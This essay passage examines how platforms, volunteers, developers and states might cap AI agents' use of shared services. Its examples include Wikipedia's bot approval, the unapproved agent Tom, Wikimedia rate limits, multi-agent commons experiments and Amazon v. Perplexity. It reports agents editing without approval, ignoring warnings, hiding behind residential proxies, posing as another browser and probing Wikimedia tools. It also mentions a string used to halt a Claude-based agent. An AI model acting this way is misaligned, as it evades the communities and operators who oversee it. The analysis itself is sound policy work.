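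Unlike the fee on Ethereum, maxlag is voluntary. An operator can raise the value to ten or leave the parameter out, and the server won't refuse the request for that reason. The system works because operators could lose their bot flag and other editors know who they are, but an agent without approval doesn't have these reasons to wait.

Maxlag can also make bots wait too long. In spring 2026, the reported lag stayed extremely high for several days, mostly because of one server in the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. Bots that respected the limit had to keep retrying or stop.

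### What happens when a bot stops, and whether bots fight

Keeping bots out can also slow the removal of vandalism. ClueBot NG, a bot that detects and reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns as natural experiments. While the bot was offline, people and other tools eventually reverted most of what it would have caught, but bad edits stayed up for almost twice as long.

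Nobody chose when the bot would fail, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the bot saved time. The comparison also shows how much Wikipedia relied on one program that volunteers maintained. A strict cap on all automated edits would have had some of the same effects as a breakdown.

A few years later, researchers disagreed about whether approved bots interfere with each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of three times. The paper described some of the bot exchanges as sterile fights that went on for years.

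Geiger and Halfaker replied in a paper later that year, in which they repeated the analysis and also looked at what the bots had been doing. They found that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For example, Wikipedia uses redirects to send readers from an alternative title to the right article. If someone renames an article, a bot updates the redirects. If someone later restores the old name, another bot changes them back. Software that compares versions of the page counts the second bot's edit as a revert, although both edits were correct when they were made.

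Geiger and Halfaker have the better argument, because a count of reverts can't distinguish a disagreement from an update. The genuine conflicts they found were rare. This is encouraging about bots with narrow, public tasks and operators who answer complaints, but it is little evidence about AI agents that choose their own tasks.

### The agent known as Tom

In March 2026, editors dealt with an agent that had skipped the approval process. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on the blog The Wikipedian, describes how an account of that name edited articles on AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones, including a competent summary of Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

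The agent, Tom, then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI. It ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account because, according to Gizmodo, Tom was an unapproved bot. Administrators didn't need to show that its edits were wrong or too fast.

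Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages, so within a week or so the editor who had blocked Tom asked what its purpose had been. The agent replied at length and named a person as its operator. This was awkward for editors, because Wikipedia forbids revealing other users' real identities and nobody knew whether the name was correct. Someone posted the string again, but it had no effect. An editor found evidence in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the software in the meantime.

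Tom then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and lost access to its talk page. It published its version of events on a blog and on Moltbook. In the blog post, it accepted that the block was fair but objected to the questioning. Gizmodo reports that the operator "might have suggested" the protest posts, so they are poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

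Editors disagreed over whether the existing rules were enough. Some pointed to the rule on "bot-like editing", which lets administrators stop large-scale edits that cause errors or go against consensus, whether a person or a program makes them. Others replied that an agent can do harm at an ordinary person's pace. The Wikipedian reports that Tom edited at such a pace, although Tom described its editing as "at scale" in a blog post.

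On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was adding AI-generated text to various articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. An administrator blocked this account too. Tom was easy to identify because it said it was an AI agent, but an agent that writes well and doesn't disclose what it is could go unnoticed for much longer.

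The next day, editors adopted a stricter rule on AI text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that it prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with some exceptions. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the previous guideline had banned only generating new articles from scratch. Editors can still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

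Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that the vote was 40 to 2 and that Tom was not the reason for the change. Administrators had been receiving more and more reports about AI text for months. They could already delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, under a policy that 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair that the rule addressed problems with both people and AI agents.

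The new rule covers the text, whoever submits it, so editors don't have to prove that an account belongs to an agent. For agents that write articles, it amounts to a cap of zero. It still allows other work, such as finding errors or news for people to act on. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents could alert editors to niche news, but he doesn't trust them to edit directly.

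This conflicts with the view of Pattison and colleagues that agents should have the same access as their users. Almost anyone may edit Wikipedia, so by this reasoning almost anyone's agent should be able to. But the bot policy subjects automated editing to extra scrutiny, because a bot can edit much faster than its operator and a person checks each edit less carefully. That is a good reason to require approval for an agent that makes hundreds of edits, but a weaker reason to stop someone's agent from fixing one broken link.

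### Limits on automated reading

Most automated traffic never changes a page. Crawlers download articles and images, often to train language models, and the load falls on servers instead of editors. According to MediaWiki, the site for the software that runs Wikipedia, bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. If people account for the rest, a bot's page view is on average at least 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

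The difference comes from what bots read. People mostly want popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these in five caching centres around the world. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the main data centres have to serve. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's newspaper, reprinted the Foundation's warning that growing demand for images leaves less capacity for surges of readers after a major event.

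Even these figures may be too low. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that some visits the Foundation had counted as human in 2025 came from bots designed to avoid detection.

In March 2026, the Foundation began introducing rate limits across all its projects. Tweed (2026) explained in *New global API rate limits* that about 33% of requests to the Foundation's APIs came from unidentified clients, a share the Foundation wanted to reduce. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* listed the limits later that month, when some were still under discussion.

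| Client | Requests per hour | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Identified only by internet address | 500 | 12,000 |
| Browser without a login | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Logged-in bot without a flag | 10,000 | 240,000 |
| Bot with a flag on any Wikimedia wiki | "Very high" | Not stated |

These limits reward clients for identifying themselves, but a scraper with 20 IP addresses can make as many requests as a logged-in bot. Scrapers already use residential proxies to look like ordinary readers.

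Companies that need more can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, a separate service for heavy commercial use. Enterprise also has a free tier, and Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reports that its monthly allowance for one API rose from 5,000 requests to 50,000 in June. An unidentified address can make 360,000 requests to the ordinary APIs in 30 days, so the limits alone give a small company little reason to switch. They matter much more to a company that wants millions of pages quickly.

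The Foundation sets these limits itself, while the community decides which bots may edit. A bot flag from any wiki's community exempts an account from the new limits, which lets the Foundation use volunteers' judgement about who is trustworthy. But there are hundreds of wikis, and someone who wants the exemption can apply to the one with the easiest approval process. Personhood credentials have a similar weakness when a site accepts several issuers.

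Some volunteers lost access when the limits took effect. One had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, which averages about 139 an hour around the clock, and a tool may need several requests for each edit. This volunteer reported that two tools for labelling images had stopped working. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the Foundation, replied that the Foundation couldn't distinguish such tools from commercial scrapers unless users logged in or the tools ran on Wikimedia's own hosting service.

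Other tools had similar trouble. In January, stricter enforcement interrupted logins to a dashboard run by Wiki Education, which helps students edit Wikipedia. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026), an engineer said this happened because the dashboard hadn't identified itself as the rules require. *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits* discusses how developers of a service that matches data to Wikidata redirected its traffic to Wikimedia's hosting, which is exempt. Each of these problems had a technical fix, but volunteers had to do most of the work.

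### Slow approval and agents that never apply

Approval can be slow because volunteers have to discuss the task, supervise the trial and judge the results. One volunteer developer, objecting to the new reading limits, said that getting a flag on English Wikipedia could take a month or more of discussion. Someone with a useful task that takes an afternoon might not apply. The Bot Approvals Group can approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, but a member still has to read the request.

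This delay works somewhat like a price. Operators have to spend time on a public discussion and risk their reputations, which discourages careless applications without excluding people who have no money. The process favours established editors, though, and would probably slow down a lot if AI tools made bots easy to write and thousands of people applied.

The process also depends on a limited number of volunteers. Editors make the rules for a resource they share, like the fishing and farming communities Ostrom studied, and they know which edits cause trouble. But nobody has to volunteer, and the same people may be reviewing new articles, investigating suspected agents and answering bot requests. If they leave, the remaining editors have more to check.

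The hardest problem is an operator who ignores the process. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some of these edits were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to do this with Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that almost all the edits were tests, that none were on pages general readers see, and that the Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

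The agents' traffic may have done more harm than their edits. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), heavy use by the agents may have contributed to a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service in May, though the Foundation did not establish that it was the cause. Delays at this service can also hold up approved bots through maxlag, so agents that break the rules may delay operators who follow them.

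Administrators can block an unapproved bot on sight, but they have to notice it first. The Foundation looked for OpenAI's agents only after other organisations had reported similar activity, and it published its findings about five months after the outage. The bot policy requires operators to repair the damage their bots cause, but its main sanction is a block. A block is a very small penalty for a company that never applied for an account, though it is a serious one for a volunteer who has spent years building a reputation on Wikipedia.

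## Who should set and enforce the limits

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation channels whose users make their own rules, as Wikipedia's editors do. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to follow and failed ones tended not to.

### Ostrom's eight principles

| Principle | A case that meets it | A case that breaks it |
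|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource and what the resource includes | Every Canadian stock order passes through a licensed broker and carries an identifier | Anyone could register an agent on Moltbook with a single request |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more | Each GitHub project picks its own cap, and DataFusion's contributors run tests on their own computing allowance | arXiv has one cap for all fields, although AI papers have grown much faster than the rest |
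| 3. Most people who live under the rules can help change them | Wikipedia's editors write the bot policy | Google writes Gmail's rules for senders |
| 4. Monitors watch the users and the resource, and answer to the users | Anyone can check how full each Ethereum block was | Australian agencies don't record which requests people wrote with AI |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | Gmail delivers mail less reliably as complaints rise, then withdraws its help until the sender improves | With a rate-limiting nullifier, one message too many can cost the whole deposit |
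| 6. People can settle disputes cheaply and quickly | Australia's regulator reviews refused information requests, though it takes seven months on average | Transformers and Click closed hundreds of flagged pull requests without giving a reason |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | The Wikimedia Foundation exempts bots that volunteers have approved from its reading limits | Until June 2026, GitHub projects had no built-in way to cap open pull requests |
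| 8. Large systems have several layers of rules | GitHub has limits for accounts, projects and organisations | A sender who reaches one project's limit can move on to hundreds of others |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies that tested the principles on real communities and found the principles well supported. Most of this evidence comes from case studies of natural resources, so it can't prove that adopting a principle makes a community succeed, and it is only weak evidence about websites.

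The review also split three of the principles in two. One of these splits, between monitoring the users and monitoring the resource, is especially useful online. Ethereum measures its load exactly but has no way to count the people behind it. Wikipedia's editors know who operates a bot, but they have no running count of the reviewer hours still available.

### What is different online

Ostrom's communities mostly had stable membership. A farmer whose family has used the same channel for generations loses a great deal if the neighbours cut off the water. Suppose someone gains $g$ by breaking a limit, the chance of being caught is $q$, and expulsion costs them $V$. Keeping to the limit pays only if

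$$g < qV$$

If a replacement account costs five cents and moderators catch and ban one offender in five, the expected penalty for an offence is one cent. For a volunteer who would pay $100 to keep an account, it is $20. If newcomers must wait a month before posting, and a month's access is worth $10 to them, the expected penalty for the user with the cheap account rises to about $2.

Graduated penalties also work less well when accounts are easy to create. A warning for a first offence makes sense when each person can get only one, but someone with fifty accounts can get a warning on each of them.

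Mutual monitoring is also harder. Ostrom described irrigation systems where farmers take turns, and the next farmer waits nearby for the current one to finish. Watching takes little effort, and the waiting farmer has a strong interest in stopping an overrun. An author whose paper is stuck in arXiv's queue can't see whose papers are ahead of it. The people who create the load also often don't bear it. Fishers who take too much reduce their own future catch, but a stranger who floods a software project may never need its maintainers again. ICLR's rule that ties submissions to qualified reviewers partly restores the link between creating load and bearing it.

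Users who know each other can also negotiate, complain and shame one another. Anonymous credentials can give each person one allowance, which addresses the first principle, but they can't replace this because they are designed to prevent the lasting reputation that neighbours have.

Wikipedia's regular editors come closest to Ostrom's communities, but bot operators who never apply for approval feel little of this pressure.

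### Do agents hold back on their own?

Limits would matter less if agents restrained themselves. GovSim, a simulation Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether groups of five language-model agents would do so. In its fishing scenario, a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If less than five tonnes remain, the fishery collapses.

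In one simulation, five AI agents share a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish. If each takes ten tonnes a month, the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100, and the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the next month's fishing empties the lake. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource going for all twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models are now old, so their survival rates are weak evidence about current ones.

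Greater reasoning ability didn't reliably help models cooperate in a 2025 experiment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common pot, but each player does better by contributing nothing. Players could join a group where they could pay to punish or reward others, or a group without that option. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series struggled to cooperate, while some conventional models cooperated consistently.

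Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested a setting closer to a busy server. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of a resource with a fixed capacity. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it stayed away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity and recent demand but couldn't communicate. The experiment had 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

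With four agents and a capacity of two, the system is overloaded when three or four ask at once. If each agent tossed a coin, this would happen with probability

$$\frac{4 + 1}{16} = 31.25\%$$

because four of the 16 equally likely outcomes have three requests and one has four. Groups of smaller models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson caution that the groups also differed in other ways, such as the personalities in the agents' instructions, so the result doesn't show that larger models are worse. The larger ones included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, both well behind today's best.

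The comparison with coin tosses is more informative. The scoring penalised agents for adding to an overload, so they had a selfish reason to avoid it, yet they still did worse than chance. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models reason alike and so act together. But in runs with three agents that shared a personality, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated by the paper's own measure. Four independent agents that each made a request 74% of the time would cause overload about as often as the larger models did, so too many requests alone could explain the result.

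With three agents and a capacity of one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, while agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25%. A developer could therefore reduce load by making its agents more cautious by default. But a principal can usually change those instructions and has a reason to, because the agents that made the fewest requests went, on average, up to 73.5 rounds in a row without getting anything.

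Developers can help more by building limits into software than by asking models to show restraint. An agent can obey a server's instruction to wait, add a random delay before retrying and stop when its budget runs out, without predicting what other agents will do. But these measures cover only that developer's agents. Reid and colleagues similarly point out that a company can control every agent in its own claims department, but needs agreements with others in a shared marketplace and has to rely on public infrastructure on the open internet.

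### The case against platform discretion

Platforms are the obvious enforcers because they can refuse requests from any developer's agents. Pattison and colleagues object that US law and terms of service give platforms almost unlimited discretion to refuse, and propose three principles to limit that discretion.

Anyone allowed to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. A platform can reasonably stop a subscriber from lending a login to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid. Using an agent doesn't lose the platform a customer, so Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a browser the user has chosen.

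The comparison is weaker when the agent uses much more than its owner would. A newspaper may set its subscription price on the assumption that people read about 20 articles a day, but an agent can read 2,000. Pattison and colleagues accept that agents should face the same limits as their users, but many services never needed to state a limit because people's limited attention kept use low. A volume cap per principal makes the right to delegate easier to defend, because the platform can allow any agent without allowing unlimited use.

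Platforms should disclose which agents they block or slow down and why. Agents should identify themselves and say whom they act for. On platforms that allow anonymous browsing, an agent would need to show only that someone has authorised it. Bandara and colleagues propose a file called agents.txt, in which each site would publish its access rules in machine-readable form.

A restriction must be proportional, which means that it addresses a concrete risk, no milder measure would work as well, and its benefits outweigh its harms. Server load, fraud, privacy, safety and the protection of spaces meant for people, such as support groups, can all justify limits. Protecting a competitive position or keeping customers' data locked in cannot justify them. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising revenue can justify them either, since people may already use ad blockers.

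Platforms usually reply that they own the servers and shouldn't have to help their rivals. US competition law largely supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to aid competitors. Pattison and colleagues therefore want new legislation. In the meantime, they suggest that the Federal Trade Commission treat secret blocking as a deceptive practice when a company has led customers to expect full access.

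Platforms also worry that a right of access for agents would let in scrapers that collect training data. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that these scrapers generated up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. The proposal wouldn't protect scrapers, but platforms would need a way to tell them apart from users' agents, and signed requests alone don't provide one.

The three principles are a good test of whether a platform should exclude agents, but they don't determine how high a cap should be. A cap of two posts a day or twenty could be proportionate, depending on how many reviewers there are and how much delay people will accept, so only someone who knows the review queue can choose between them.

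### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American lawsuit about access for agents concerns the assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon (2025) complained in an October letter that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had refused to follow its rules for agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Perplexity had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

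Transparency about agents depends on limits to platforms' discretion to block them. A developer has little reason to label its agents honestly if the label mainly gets them blocked, and a platform can't apply a fair cap to agents it can't recognise.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused that order about a week later. Pattison and colleagues saw the district court's order as a sign of an emerging rule that agents need permission from both the user and the platform.

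The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August. The judges found that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

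The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, and it was a decision about a temporary order, so the case continues. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Amazon might therefore have claims against users instead.

If courts treat the user as the one who acts, it makes sense to count all of a user's agents towards that user's limit. But a user who asks an agent to find a cheaper kettle may not know how many requests it will send, and the developer can much more easily prevent a mistake.

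Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter because the ruling depended on the user being the one who accessed the store. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the stores where Muse can shop.

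Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it argues should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The table applies Pattison and colleagues' principles to Amazon's more specific complaints about the two agents.

| Amazon's complaint | Would it justify a restriction? |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't identify itself | Yes, if identifying itself wouldn't simply lead to a ban |
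| Muse appears to store customers' login details | Yes, if true, though Meta maintains that Muse can't see passwords |
| Muse copies account data | Yes, if it goes beyond what the user authorised |
| Agents bypass Amazon's personalised shopping pages | Probably not, because customers can choose how they shop |
| Amazon has to spend money tracking and blocking Comet | Not on its own, because the expense comes from enforcing the ban |

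The last of the five complaints, reported by Retail Insight Network, is the closest to a claim about congestion, but such a claim would compare the cost of serving an agent's order with the cost of serving a person's. If an agent makes 20 times as many requests per order, Amazon could cap or charge for those requests and still accept the order. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant and sells advertising in its store, so it has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out.

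In older trespass cases, which Pattison and colleagues review, courts did consider load. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a company whose crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. The court didn't count the time employees spent reading them. On this reasoning, trespass law may protect a server from a flood of agents, but it won't protect the time of a maintainer or moderator whose computer still works.

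Congress could decide the question of access directly. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act). Pattison and colleagues describe their own proposals as very close to it. The draft has no legal force, because senators circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill.

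Pattison and colleagues consider transparency the most realistic subject for legislation. Transparency rules are also easier to enforce than a general right of access. A regulator can check whether a platform has published its limits and follows them, whereas a right of access would require judges to decide how many requests each platform can reasonably handle.

### Could a law limit how much people say?

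The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech only from the government, so private platforms can cap posts without violating it. A law that set a cap would have to pass the courts' test for rules on the time, place and manner of speech. The law can't depend on what people say, it must be narrowly tailored to a significant public interest, and it must leave people other good ways to communicate. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court used this test to uphold New York's control of the sound volume at concerts in Central Park.

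Tam (2025), in *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves*, argues that a limit on the volume of online speech could pass too. Tam would limit how much engagement any single post can receive, regardless of its content. The argument relies on a statement by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the platform's rules. A limit on engagement would therefore reduce the spread of harmful posts without anyone judging their content.

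Tam's main example is a false story about back-dated postal votes in the 2020 US election. More than 81,000 Twitter users spread one man's posts in over 122,000 tweets, and almost all the discussion came from that source. Tam thinks a limit would leave enough other ways to communicate, because important news also spreads through other posts and media.

A limit on each post's reach wouldn't do much about agents. If each post can reach 10,000 people, an agent that writes 100 versions can reach a million. Tam acknowledges that people could post near-copies and expects platforms to develop tools to detect them, but rewording a post with a language model takes almost no effort. The limit also wouldn't help moderators, who would have 100 posts to check instead of one. A cap on posts per person would reduce the load more directly and could be just as neutral about content.

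A legal cap would still face serious objections:

- In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, partly because they reduced the quantity of political speech. It also rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to make others relatively louder. A legal cap would therefore need a better justification than balance, such as a queue that has stopped working.
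- In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds as protected speech. A law that forced platforms to limit popular posts would restrict the platforms as well as their users.
- A cap per person requires some check on identity, and the Court has long protected anonymous political speech. Anonymous credentials would weaken this objection, provided that people without documents could get them.

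The government can charge for speech in some circumstances. The Supreme Court allowed a parade fee that covered the cost of administration and policing in *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), but struck down a flat tax on people who distributed religious literature door to door in *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943). In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), it rejected a permit fee that officials could raise if they expected a hostile crowd. By analogy, a public office might be able to charge for the load a submission creates, but not for how much people dislike it. A private service such as Gmail can penalise senders whose messages annoy people, but a government that did the same would probably lose in court.

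### Five possible authorities

Each possible authority has different information and different reasons to misuse its power.

| Authority | What it knows about load | Power to enforce | Accountable to | Interest in excluding others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Its own servers and queues | Can refuse any action immediately | Its owners, and users who can leave | Strong if it sells a rival agent, weak at a nonprofit such as arXiv |
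| User community | How long each item takes to review | Depends on volunteers and the platform's tools | Its members, but rarely newcomers | May favour insiders |
| Agent developer | Its own agents' activity on every platform | Can stop all the agents it runs, but not modified copies on users' computers | Customers, who often want more output | Little reason to limit its own agents |
| Intermediary | Traffic across many sites, but not reviewers' time | Can block a sender at thousands of sites | The companies that pay it | May favour users of its own identity or payment service |
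| State | Its own services | Fines and court orders, which are slow and stop at the border | Voters and courts | May want to silence critics |

No authority does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. The platform should set the numerical limit, or the volunteers should where they do the reviewing. They are the first to notice when a queue grows, and they can change a limit within days. Legislators can't act that quickly, and one number for all platforms would break Ostrom's second principle, that rules should fit local conditions.

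Platforms need help to count people instead of accounts. Credential issuers can provide it, as long as there are several and people can appeal a refusal. Companies that run agents could also have a duty to check their agents' activity against limits they choose themselves, as American stockbrokers must do with orders. This would give the companies a reason to stop a faulty agent before a platform notices it. The duty would have covered the suspected OpenAI agents on Wikimedia's sites, but it would not cover someone running an open model at home.

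The state should set caps and charges for its own services, where it must also protect people's right to file. For private platforms, it can do more good by requiring them to publish their limits, explain refusals and offer a quick appeal, and by stopping dominant companies from using congestion as an excuse to exclude competitors.

One simple safeguard is to give each principal the same allowance whichever agent they use. If Amazon lets its own assistant make 200 product searches a day for a customer, it should let that customer's Comet or Muse make 200 as well. Regulators could check this by running the same shopping task through each agent. The check would miss some favouritism, because a platform's own assistant can read the platform's database directly, without sending requests that count towards the limit. To compare the real load, regulators would need the platform's internal records.
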